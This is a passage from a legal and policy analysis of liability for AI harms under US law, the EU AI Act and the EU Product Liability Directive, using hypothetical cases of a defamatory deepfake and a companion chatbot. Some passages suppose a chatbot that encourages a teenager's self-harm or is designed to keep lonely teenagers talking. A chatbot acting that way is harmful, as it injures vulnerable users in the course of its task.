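Congress has left Section 230 in place but added duties for hosts in a separate law. The Take It Down Act, in force since May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026, hosts have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this rule, so a victim gets no damages under it if a host ignores the request. Senator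 Ted Cruz, one of the Act's sponsors, has stressed that it created this procedure "without amending Section 230", according to a hearing transcript published by Tech Policy Press.

| Measure | Main effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Crime for publishers of intimate images, 48-hour removal duty for hosts | In force |
| DEFIANCE Act | Victims of sexual deepfakes could sue the people who made or shared them | Passed the Senate in January 2026, apparently not the House |
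| NO FAKES Act | Federal right over digital replicas of one's voice and likeness | Introduced in April 2025, apparently not passed |
| PROTECT Act | Immediate repeal of Section 230 | Introduced, apparently not passed |
| Sunset Section 230 Act | Repeal two years after the bill becomes law | Introduced, apparently not passed |
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | No immunity for generative AI | Introduced in 2023, lapsed |

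Any of these bills that has not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The NO FAKES Act goes furthest in making the companies that build AI tools liable. The 2025 version would make a company liable for offering a product designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas of specific people. The maker of a general-purpose video model would probably not be liable, as under the Danish rule on tools. Hosts would be protected if they removed replicas after notice. The bill also classes the right it would create over replicas as intellectual property under Section 230, so a host that ignored a notice could not claim immunity.

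The DEFIANCE Act would give victims a claim against individuals without changing hosts' immunity. This would help only victims who can find the person responsible. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) cites testimony to Minnesota legislators from RAINN, an anti-sexual-violence organisation, that more than half of victims don't know who that person is.

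Senator Josh Hawley's 2023 bill would have settled the dispute over AI output by excluding AI from Section 230 immunity, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it in the Senate by objecting (Fortune, 2025). A full repeal of Section 230 would force courts to return to the older rules on publishers and distributors. A host might then be liable for posts it knew about, roughly as in the EU, or face greater liability because it moderated, as in Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy (1995). The AI LEAD Act would instead treat AI systems as products.

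States have also acted. Minnesota's ban on "nudification", in force from August 2026, applies to services that let people make realistic intimate images of identifiable individuals, with fines of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI sued, arguing that the ban violates freedom of speech. In September, a federal judge let the ban stand for the time being, writing that the state had concluded that "curtailing user violations after harmful images are circulated is not enough" (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*). In early October, an appeals court temporarily blocked it (MPR News, 2026, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*).

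Minnesota also has a law that punishes people who knowingly share election deepfakes to harm a candidate or influence a vote. X argued that Section 230 overrides the law, but a federal judge rejected that claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. The judge did not decide X's separate free speech claim in that ruling. The Constitution may therefore still limit what states can require of AI companies, even where Section 230 does not.

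### The fake confession under American law

The nurse can sue the man for defamation, because the immunity doesn't cover people's own posts. The social network is almost certainly immune from a defamation claim, whether it removes the video within two hours or never removes it. The Take It Down Act doesn't help her, because the video is not intimate. She may have a claim against the network over her likeness in a court that follows the Third Circuit, but she would have to prove that the network violated the state's law.

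In the earlier example, a host in the EU could owe up to 300 of the 1,000 in harm if it ignored reports. An American host would owe nothing, so moderation is worth its cost only if it brings other benefits, such as keeping advertisers. The host also has no legal reason to pay a developer for a filter.

The app company is in a weaker position than the network. Its software generated the nurse's face, voice and movements, which are the company's own creation under the reasoning in *Bouck*. The man wrote the confession word for word, and the company could argue that his words made the video defamatory. That argument is not very convincing, because the harm came from the nurse appearing to say them.

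Without the immunity, the nurse would still have to prove negligence, which is hard when the man himself chose to post the video. A claim against a separate developer would be even harder.

These obstacles affect whether the company builds the filter, which costs 150 and prevents 800 of harm. If victims recover their losses with probability *p*, the filter saves the company 800*p* in damages. When *p* is below 18.75 percent, the company saves money by leaving the filter out, even without immunity.

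The result could be different if the man made the video with Grok on X, since X would then supply the AI as well as host the post. A proposed class action by women over sexual deepfakes made with Grok is continuing in California (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*) and could test this. People on X also ask Grok to check whether viral videos are real, which complicates the question further (Villanueva, 2026, *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*). If someone asked about the nurse's video and Grok replied that she had confessed, X might be immune for the video but liable for the reply.

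## The EU AI Act and the duties of developers and deployers

The EU's AI Act requires companies to take precautions against harm from their AI systems. Regulators enforce these duties with fines, and the Act gives victims no claim for damages. Most of the duties fall on the companies that train models and build services on them, whereas the Digital Services Act and Section 230 deal mainly with hosts.

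Under Article 85, anyone can complain to a regulator about a breach of the Act, but the regulator decides whether to take action. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), fines go into the EU budget if they are imposed by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest AI companies. This law amended the Act from 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

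Victims can still sue under national law, and a breach of the Act may help their case. In Germany, for example, someone who is at fault for breaching a law meant to protect others must pay for the resulting harm, but it is unsettled which of the AI Act's duties count as protective in this sense. The Act, as amended, also leaves the safe harbour for hosts unchanged (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

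### Duties of each party

The company that trained a model and the company that sells an app built on it are both "providers", but their duties differ because the Act has separate rules for models and for finished systems.

| Party under the Act | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training data | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
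| Provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" (Article 55) | Also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | The same |
| Provider of a high-risk system (Article 16) | Manage risks, control data quality, keep records, design for human oversight, assess the system before sale | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system (Article 26) | Follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs | The same |
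| Provider of a chatbot or generative system (Article 50) | Tell people they are dealing with AI, put machine-readable marks on output | August 2026, or December 2026 for marking by older systems |
| Professional deployer that makes a deepfake (Article 50) | Disclose that it is artificial | August 2026 |

Article 55 is the closest the Act comes to a general duty to make models safe. It applies to the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test the model by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the systemic risks it finds. These are large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons, so a false video of one nurse would not qualify.

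High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants or decide who gets credit, and safety components in products such as medical devices. Deployers of these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months and suspend use of a system if they have reason to think it is dangerous. The logs could help a victim prove what happened if a court orders the deployer to hand them over.

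The Act imposes no deployer duties on private users, so the conduct of the man with the video app is left to criminal law and to rules like Denmark's planned ban.

### Later dates for high-risk systems

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council explained that technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

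Companies also have a reason to launch before these dates. A company that has lawfully put a high-risk system on the market by then can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. For other systems, a developer that makes a major safety improvement in 2028 could become subject to all the new requirements, which it could have avoided by leaving the old design alone.

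### How responsibility moves

Suppose a recruitment firm takes a general chatbot and sells it as a tool for ranking job applicants. The firm has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose, so under Article 25 it becomes the provider, with the provider's duties. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 25* applies this rule to distributors, importers, deployers and any other third party.

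The chatbot's developer is then no longer the provider of that system. It must still give the recruitment firm technical documentation, explain the known limitations and failures, and allow access for testing. This makes economic sense because each company knows things the other does not.

But the developer can easily avoid the duty to help by clearly stating, for example in its terms of use, that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A firm that ignores this ban has all of a provider's duties but little of the information it needs to meet them. When a company supplies a model or other component for a high-risk system, it and the system's provider must agree in writing on what information and access the supplier will give. The Omnibus added fines for breaking either rule.

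Article 25 best fits a chain of two companies. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of company: those that train foundation models, fine-tune them, integrate them into products, or deploy the products. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, also finds that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles defined in the Act.

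A different test applies to companies that modify a general-purpose model. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if its changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If training the original took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴. An app company that fine-tunes the model with 10²² operations uses half a percent of the threshold amount, so it does not become the model's provider. A company that crossed the threshold would have to document only its own changes, unless the model posed systemic risk.

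The threshold is easy to apply, but the amount of computing a company has done is a poor guide to how dangerous the result is. Training away a model's refusals usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it originally. A company could therefore remove every safeguard from a model without becoming its provider, although it would still be the provider of any app it sold using the altered model.

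### Open-source releases

Developers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, do not have to prepare the technical documentation that Article 53 otherwise requires for regulators and for companies building on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and summarise the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the developer of a very powerful open-weight model has the same duties as the developer of a comparable closed model.

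The Act does not apply to open-source systems, as opposed to models, unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5, which bans certain practices, or Article 50, which sets transparency rules. A free nudification app therefore gets no exemption. But the Act counts a system as supplied on the market only if this is done in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the system is free. A hobbyist who uploads an altered image generator without a commercial purpose may not meet that definition.

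### The ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the ban, told Euronews (2026) that there was a perceived gap in the law on deepfakes. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* notes, for example, that stand-alone nudification apps can fall outside the Digital Services Act.

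A provider breaks the ban in either of two situations. One is that it sells a system intended to make such images. The other concerns general image tools. Here the provider is in breach if three things are true:

1. The system's design or capabilities make such images a reasonably foreseeable result that people can reproduce.
2. People can get that result without significant technical modification.
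3. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that comes to light.

The European Parliament and Council list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. This resembles a negligence standard, but a regulator applies it and can do so before anyone is harmed. A company that makes a tool for consensual sexual images must also have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

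Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. A marketing agency breaks the ban if it tricks a well-protected tool into making a nude image of an actress, but not if a badly protected tool produces one by accident while the agency is making ordinary advertisements.

A duty to remove an image begins once somebody has found it. A company could remove every reported image within an hour and still break the nudification ban if its tool kept making new ones. The ban also covers images that nobody publishes, such as those a blackmailer sends only to the victim. However, one prohibited image does not prove a breach, because somebody may have got around adequate safeguards. The ban does not get that image taken down, so the victim still needs the Digital Services Act or national law.

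The ban has significant gaps. It does not apply to realistic pictures of someone in a bikini if they show no intimate parts or sexual activity, however humiliating the pictures are. It also excludes edits to an existing intimate image that do not make it more explicit, so adding a victim's name to a real nude photograph is not a breach.

The ban applies less clearly to developers of open-weight models. It covers AI "systems", and the Act generally treats a model as one component of a system, so a developer that releases only the weights could argue that it has not supplied a system. But the Omnibus mentions open-source releases in discussing how providers should correct misuse, which suggests that legislators expected the ban to cover some such releases. Even then, a developer may not breach the ban if people have to retrain the model to remove its safeguards, since that could count as significant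 technical modification. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that for small and medium-sized companies the lower amount applies. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore owe €700 million, but an app maker with a turnover of €2 million could owe at most €140,000. If a good filter costs €150,000, roughly as in the earlier example, the app maker would save money by paying the fine. A regulator can also order a system's withdrawal, and the threat of losing access to the EU market probably matters more to the app maker than the fine. Neither threat does much to deter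 an anonymous operator outside the EU.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, a separate law that would have made it easier to win damages for harm caused by AI. It would have kept national rules that require victims to prove fault, but it would have helped them with the proof.

The first would have let a court order the provider or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose relevant records, such as the documentation and logs that the AI Act requires. The victim would have needed a plausible claim and would have had to make a proper effort to obtain the evidence first. If the company refused to comply with the order, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care, though the company could have tried to rebut this.

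The second was a presumption about causation. If a victim showed that a company was at fault, for example because it had breached certain duties in the AI Act, the court would have presumed that the fault affected the system's output, as long as this was reasonably likely. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought the connection was excessively difficult to prove. In every case, the victim would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm.

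These rules could have changed companies' behavior without changing any safety duty. In the earlier example, a strictly liable developer left out the filter when only one victim in ten recovered damages. If better access to evidence raised the share to three in ten, the developer would expect to pay 300 without the filter and 210 with it, so it would build the filter. The directive's effect under fault-based rules would have been harder to predict, because a victim would first have had to show that leaving out the filter was careless.

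The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the EU's new rules on defective products, which now cover software, made another law unnecessary. Kosma Złotowski, who handled the proposal for the European Parliament's internal market committee, had called it premature.

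Axel Voss, the German MEP who led Parliament's work on the directive, opposed its withdrawal. Consumer groups asked the Commission to start work on new liability rules. Many of these groups wanted the new rules to go further than the directive and not require victims to prove fault at all.

In a July 2025 study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, the law professor Andrea Bertolini similarly argued that a directive built on national fault rules would have done little to help victims or make the law uniform. He recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator answerable to the victim. The operator would be the party that controls the system and benefits from it economically, and it could then seek contributions from others in the chain.

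Having one defendant would save victims from working out which company made the mistake. It would also avoid a problem with the withdrawn directive, which would have been most useful to people who could already identify a breach. But Bertolini's proposal depends on the AI Act's definition of high risk, which leaves out many of the systems people use to hurt each other, including most video generators.

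### The fake confession and the chatbot

In the nurse's case, the app company must put a machine-readable mark on the video. A social network could use the mark to recognise the video as artificial, but the hospital would see no sign of this unless somebody added a visible label. Only professional deployers have to disclose deepfakes, so nobody has to tell the hospital that the confession is fake.

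The app is not high-risk, and nothing in the Act stops it from producing a false confession. If the man had asked for a nude video of the nurse instead, the Act would have required the company to have adequate safeguards against it. The threat of fines therefore gives developers and app companies a strong reason to filter sexual deepfakes but almost no reason to filter defamatory videos.

If the app company failed to mark the video, a regulator could fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of its turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies. The nurse could try to use the missing mark as evidence of carelessness under national law. She would then have to show that a mark would have saved her job, for example because the social network would have labelled the video before the hospital saw it.

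The Act's bans may help more in the teenager's case. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that exploit someone's vulnerability because of age and distort that person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. The provider need not have intended the distortion, as long as the system has that effect. Exploitation is difficult to establish, however, so a company that designed its chatbot to keep lonely teenagers talking would be easier to fine than one whose chatbot encouraged self-harm without anyone having planned it.

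Otherwise, the chatbot company's main duty is to tell people they are talking to AI, which the teenager already knew. A chatbot that infers his mood from what he types is not high-risk for that reason, but one that infers it from his voice could be, because the Act classes emotion recognition from biometric data as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems will not begin until December 2027.

If the model poses systemic risk, its developer may have to report the case to the AI Office, since the definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to a person's health. The report could lead to an investigation and a safer model. The family would have no automatic right to see the report. The withdrawn directive's disclosure rule would not have changed that unless the chatbot was high-risk.

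## The EU Product Liability Directive and defective AI software

From 9 December 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), or Product Liability Directive, will require companies that sell defective software in the EU to compensate the people it injures, even if the companies took reasonable care. The directive replaces a law from 1985. Unlike the AI Act, it lets victims claim damages from the companies that make a system.

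The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 8 December. The original text said "after 9 December", but the old law covers only products marketed before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on the 9th. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May. A chatbot launched in 2025 stays under the old rules unless an update changes it so much that it counts as a new product.

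Each country has to pass its own law to put the Directive into effect, and many are late. By late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and twelve others, including Denmark, had drafts (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Five countries, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

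According to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* (2026), the Danish Ministry of Justice published a draft law for consultation on 9 January. The ministry wanted it in force by December, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), but it is unclear whether parliament has adopted it.

These delays matter because victims generally cannot use a directive against a private company until their country has passed a law to implement it. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) describes a Swedish bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027. Sweden's current rules cover only physical products, so someone injured there by a stand-alone chatbot in mid-December 2026 may have no product liability claim.

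### Products and their makers

Software, including AI systems, counts as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet. A chatbot that runs only on its company's servers is therefore a product. But according to the recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the Directive's articles, "information" such as media files and e-books is not a product.

A chatbot company could argue that its chatbot's answers are information, and that a harmful answer is no different from a harmful passage in an e-book. The argument is weak in the teenager's case, because his family would be complaining about how a system behaved over several weeks. The directive's recitals say that software can cause damage "through its execution", and that a manufacturer should be liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. The argument is stronger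 for a chatbot that gets one medical fact wrong, because a printed book could contain the same error.

The manufacturer is the company that develops a product, has someone else develop it, or sells it under its own name. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to companies that sell an AI agent under their own brand. The app company in the nurse's case is therefore a manufacturer, even though it did not train the model. The model's developer would normally be a component manufacturer. It is also liable if a defect in its model made the app defective, as long as the app company put the model into the app or agreed to its inclusion.

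If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If it has neither, they can sue a company that stores and ships its products. That last option is little help with software, which doesn't need to be shipped. An American company that sells subscriptions directly to Europeans may have no importer either.

Victims can then ask a distributor to identify a liable company in the EU, or the distributor's own supplier. A distributor that does not do so within a month becomes liable itself. The same applies to an online marketplace, such as an app store, but only if an average consumer would think that the marketplace, or a seller under its control, was supplying the product. An app store can avoid this by making clear who the seller is. The social network that carried the nurse's video did not supply the app, so she has no claim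 against it under the Directive.

Denmark's draft law would go further than the Directive. Reed Smith reports that once a victim has proved the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, a distributor would have to show that it did not make the product dangerous. EU countries cannot set stricter rules than the Directive's on matters it covers, so distributors may challenge the Danish rule in court.

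### The test for a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are "entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The test of expectations depends on what the public in general can expect, not on what the particular victim expected. Courts must consider how the company presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it, who it was for, and how any ability to keep learning after sale affects its safety.

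Foreseeable use includes some misuse. The recitals in the Council of the EU's text mention machine operators who lose concentration and the predictable behaviour of children. A company that sells a companion chatbot to teenagers therefore has to expect that some of them will be lonely or in crisis. Under the directive, warnings alone cannot make an unsafe product safe. In the American case *Walters v. OpenAI*, by contrast, ChatGPT's warnings helped OpenAI defeat a defamation claim.

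The man with the video app is a harder case. He acted deliberately, and the app did what he asked. The recitals on proof describe foreseeable use in terms of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which seems to exclude deliberate defamation. The nurse could reply that anyone selling a tool for realistic fakes knows what some customers will do with it. She would have a better argument if the video were sexual, because the AI Act's ban on nudification apps now requires safeguards against that use, and a product can be defective for lacking safety that the law requires.

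The test for a defect brings this liability closer to negligence, although lawyers call it strict. In the earlier example, a filter costing 150 prevented 800 of the 1,000 in harm. If a court decides that people can expect an image model to have such a filter, a developer that leaves it out owes up to 800. A developer that includes it probably has a non-defective product and, as under negligence, owes nothing for the remaining 200.

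The directive's recitals allow a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective, so one judgment could affect many claims. Everyone who uses a given model version gets the same trained parameters, so a victim could argue that the whole version is one series. The company could answer that its safeguards differ between apps.

### Evidence and presumptions

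The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. For AI, the company holds most of the evidence. Once a victim has made a plausible claim, a court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The company may have to compile new documents from its records, and the court can require it to present them in an understandable form. Courts can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing. Companies can ask for evidence too, so the teenager's family might have to hand over messages he sent to friends.

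The Directive also lets courts presume facts that a victim would struggle to prove. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company did not disclose evidence it had to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The product was defective |
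| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The last presumption matters most for AI. The Council's text gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a victim can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the system works. The teenager's family would still need to show that a defect was likely, perhaps with transcripts in which the chatbot failed to respond to clear signs of danger. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording, which may help victims there.

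Before the Directive, a company had a reason to avoid keeping records that might help its victims. The Directive partly corrects this by having courts presume that a product is defective if the law requires it to record its own operation and it cannot. But the AI Act's record-keeping duties cover only high-risk systems and do not start until December 2027, so most chatbots and video apps are unaffected.

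### Defences and control after sale

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it did not put the product on the market, that the defect resulted from obeying the law, or that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. For example, if a garage damages the brakes of a car that left the factory in good condition, the manufacturer is not liable because it no longer controlled the car.

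This last defence is much less useful for AI. The Directive treats a product as under the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. During that time, the manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by its software, its updates, or the lack of an update needed for safety. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it at any time, so it cannot avoid liability by showing that the chatbot was safe at launch.

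The same reasoning limits another defence, that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. This means the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, whatever the company knew. Suppose researchers show in March that a chatbot's safeguards weaken in very long conversations, and the developer fixes the problem in September. The defence may cover harm before March, but after that the defect was discoverable and the developer still controlled the product. Some countries, including Finland, do not allow this defence.

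The developer therefore has a reason to keep testing its model and to fix problems quickly. Releasing a safer version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. Reed Smith advises companies to decide who is responsible for safety updates and to document how they respond to vulnerabilities. This is only a law firm's advice, but it suggests that companies will have to keep working on safety after launch.

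Open-weight models fit this scheme less well. A developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it. The recitals exclude liability for missing security updates when the manufacturer cannot control their supply or installation. Giving up control may therefore reduce a developer's liability for problems that appear later. A victim could still argue that the model was defective from the start because its safeguards were easy to remove.

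Victims have three years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Their claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, so a company that keeps making major changes to a model may face claims over it for much longer.

### Dividing the loss between companies

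When several companies are liable for the same damage, each is liable to the victim for the full amount (joint and several liability). Suppose the teenager's injury costs €300,000 and the app company has only €50,000. If the model was defective too, the family can collect the full €300,000 from the developer, which can recover at most €50,000 from the app company. So the developer has a reason to check which companies it supplies and how they use its model.

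But the developer can defend itself by proving that the defect came from the app's design or the app company's instructions. For example, the app company might have told the model to play a devoted partner and never suggest outside help. The developer would blame those instructions, while the family would say that a safe model should have refused them. Many disputes between developers and deployers are likely to depend on whether the model should have refused the deployer's instructions.

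Companies cannot limit their liability to victims through contracts, so a clause in the chatbot's terms of use would not stop the family's claim. National law cannot cap the amount either. Companies can still agree which of them will bear the cost. The Directive specifically allows a manufacturer to agree not to seek reimbursement from a small firm whose software it uses. This protects a small model developer with a large customer, but not a small app company that depends on a large developer.

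Under the Directive, a company's liability does not fall even if a third party also contributed to the harm. If the nurse could prove that the video app was defective, the app company would owe her the full amount for any damage the Directive covers, even though the man acted deliberately. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that English law is different, and that misuse by bad actors usually protects the companies. The Directive does allow a victim's own fault to reduce the award, so a chatbot company might try to blame the teenager.

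The Directive does not require companies to buy insurance. It lets EU countries set up funds to compensate victims when the liable companies are insolvent.

### Altered models and free software

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes the manufacturer of the altered product. Where safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and makes the product more dangerous or dangerous in a new way.

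A company that trains away a model's refusals and sells the result could easily meet this test, however much computing power it used. Under the AI Act's guidelines, by contrast, it could remove every safeguard without becoming the model's provider if it used little enough computing power. The new manufacturer has the usual defences, and also escapes liability if it proves that the defect relates to a part its changes did not affect.

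The original developer may still be liable. If it authorised the modification, the change counts as within its control. Open-weight licences usually permit anyone to alter the model, which looks like authorisation. Under the recitals, however, a manufacturer does not consent to another company's component merely by making integration technically possible or by failing to prohibit it. Courts may apply similar reasoning to modifications, but a licence that expressly permits them does more than fail to prohibit them.

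The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who uploads an image model to a public repository is not liable under it. Free software can still be commercial. If a company gives its software away in exchange for personal data, the Directive applies unless the company uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. It is less clear whether the Directive applies when a company releases a free model to attract customers to its paid services.

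When a company builds a volunteer's software into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in that software. An app company that uses a volunteer's image model therefore cannot recover its losses from the volunteer under the Directive. This gives the company a strong reason to test the model and add its own filter, or to pay for a model from a developer that could share the liability. But nobody is liable under the Directive for harm done with the volunteer's model at home, because private use is not a commercial activity.

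### Losses outside the Directive

The Directive covers death, bodily injury and medically recognised psychological injury. It also covers property damage and data loss, with exceptions for professional use. Januschewsky notes that victims of property damage will no longer have to bear the first €500 themselves. Companies cannot claim for their own losses.

The directive does not cover damage to reputation, breaches of privacy, discrimination or purely financial losses, so if an AI agent makes a bad payment, the customer has to rely on a contract or other national law. ActuIA contrasts this with JPMorgan's terms, which leave customers with the losses caused by the bank's AI agent.

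The nurse's main losses are therefore outside the Directive. She could claim if the video caused a recognised condition such as depression and she could prove that the app was defective. The compensation would include the cost of treatment and the income she lost while too ill to work. It would probably not include the salary she lost when the hospital dismissed her, because her illness did not cause the dismissal.

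The Directive covers the teenager's bodily injury, and he belonged to a group whose behaviour the company should have foreseen. His family could demand the chatbot's records and might benefit from the presumption for technically complex cases. An American jury verdict has been followed by a class action in Denmark, and Danish lawyers writing in Chambers think the Directive will make the jury's kind of analysis easier. Awards will probably be smaller than in the United States, because Danish courts cannot order punitive damages and members of a class have to opt in.

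Because of these limits, the Directive gives companies a much stronger reason to prevent self-harm than to prevent false confessions. Suppose the Directive covers only a tenth of the harm from a video model. A filter that costs 150 and prevents 800 of harm would save the developer at most 80 in damages, so the developer would not buy it even if every victim won. If nearly all the harm from a chatbot is bodily injury, a filter with the same cost and effect pays for itself once about 19 percent of victims recover damages.

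### Industry, consumers and the remaining gap

Danish industry has mostly accepted the reform. Medicoindustrien's *Høringssvar vedr. høring over forslag til lov om produktansvar* (2026), from the makers of medical devices and their software, fully recognises the need for a modern law. *Høringssvar til forslag til lov om produktansvar* (2026), from the drug companies' association Lif, supports a modern system but warns against unintentionally undermining a Danish one that already works well. Both industries have long experience of strict safety rules, so their views are weak evidence of how software start-ups will cope. Januschewsky, who is about to test an app he built with AI tools, thinks the Directive matters more than the AI Act for small firms that make their own software.

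The Product Liability Directive partly meets consumer groups' demand for liability without proof of fault, but it leaves victims like the nurse to national law. The argument over the withdrawn AI Liability Directive resumed in October 2026, when members of the European Parliament split over whether to bring back AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). A Green member argued that "if a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison supports product liability in general, but the Directive already covers exploding chargers. The stronger argument for a further law is that AI can cause harm without physical or psychological injury, such as the loss of a job.

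## American lawsuits and bills that treat AI as a product

American product liability is mostly state law that judges have developed case by case. No federal statute settles whether a chatbot is a product, so injured users and their families are asking courts to decide. The EU has settled the question by directive. By late 2026, the main American chatbot cases had produced some preliminary rulings and several settlements, but apparently no verdict.

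### Design defects and failures to warn

A product has a design defect if the danger comes from the way the company planned it, so that every copy has the same flaw. Under the consumer-expectation test, one of two that American courts use, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal or foreseeable use. This test works well for a car whose brakes fail but is harder to apply to a chatbot, because few people have a clear idea of how safe a chatbot should be after weeks of conversation.

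The risk-utility test compares the dangers of a design with its benefits and with the cost of a safer alternative. In the earlier example, a filter costing 150 would prevent 800 of harm, so an image model without it would probably fail the test. The developer could reply that the filter also blocks many harmless requests. Many states require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. California, where most of the injury suits against OpenAI are, lets victims use either test, and once they show that the design caused the injury, the company has to justify the design.

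A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a risk it knew or should have known about. The victim must show that a warning would have made a difference. That may be difficult in the teenager's case because a boy in crisis might ignore a warning, but his parents could have stepped in if they had been warned.

### A product, a service or speech

Whether AI counts as a product matters because strict liability generally covers only products. Someone injured by a service usually has to prove negligence, and speech has constitutional protection. In 1991, the Ninth Circuit rejected a product liability claim against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia. Two people had relied on the book and eaten poisonous mushrooms, but the court held that the ideas in it were not a product. A chatbot company would be much safer from liability if courts treated it like that publisher.

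Product liability developed around physical goods such as cars and medicines (McGuireWoods' *Can Social Media or AI Be a Defective Product?*, 2026). Courts have usually seen software as a service (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026), and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in court filings (National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). Google argues that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability (Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026).

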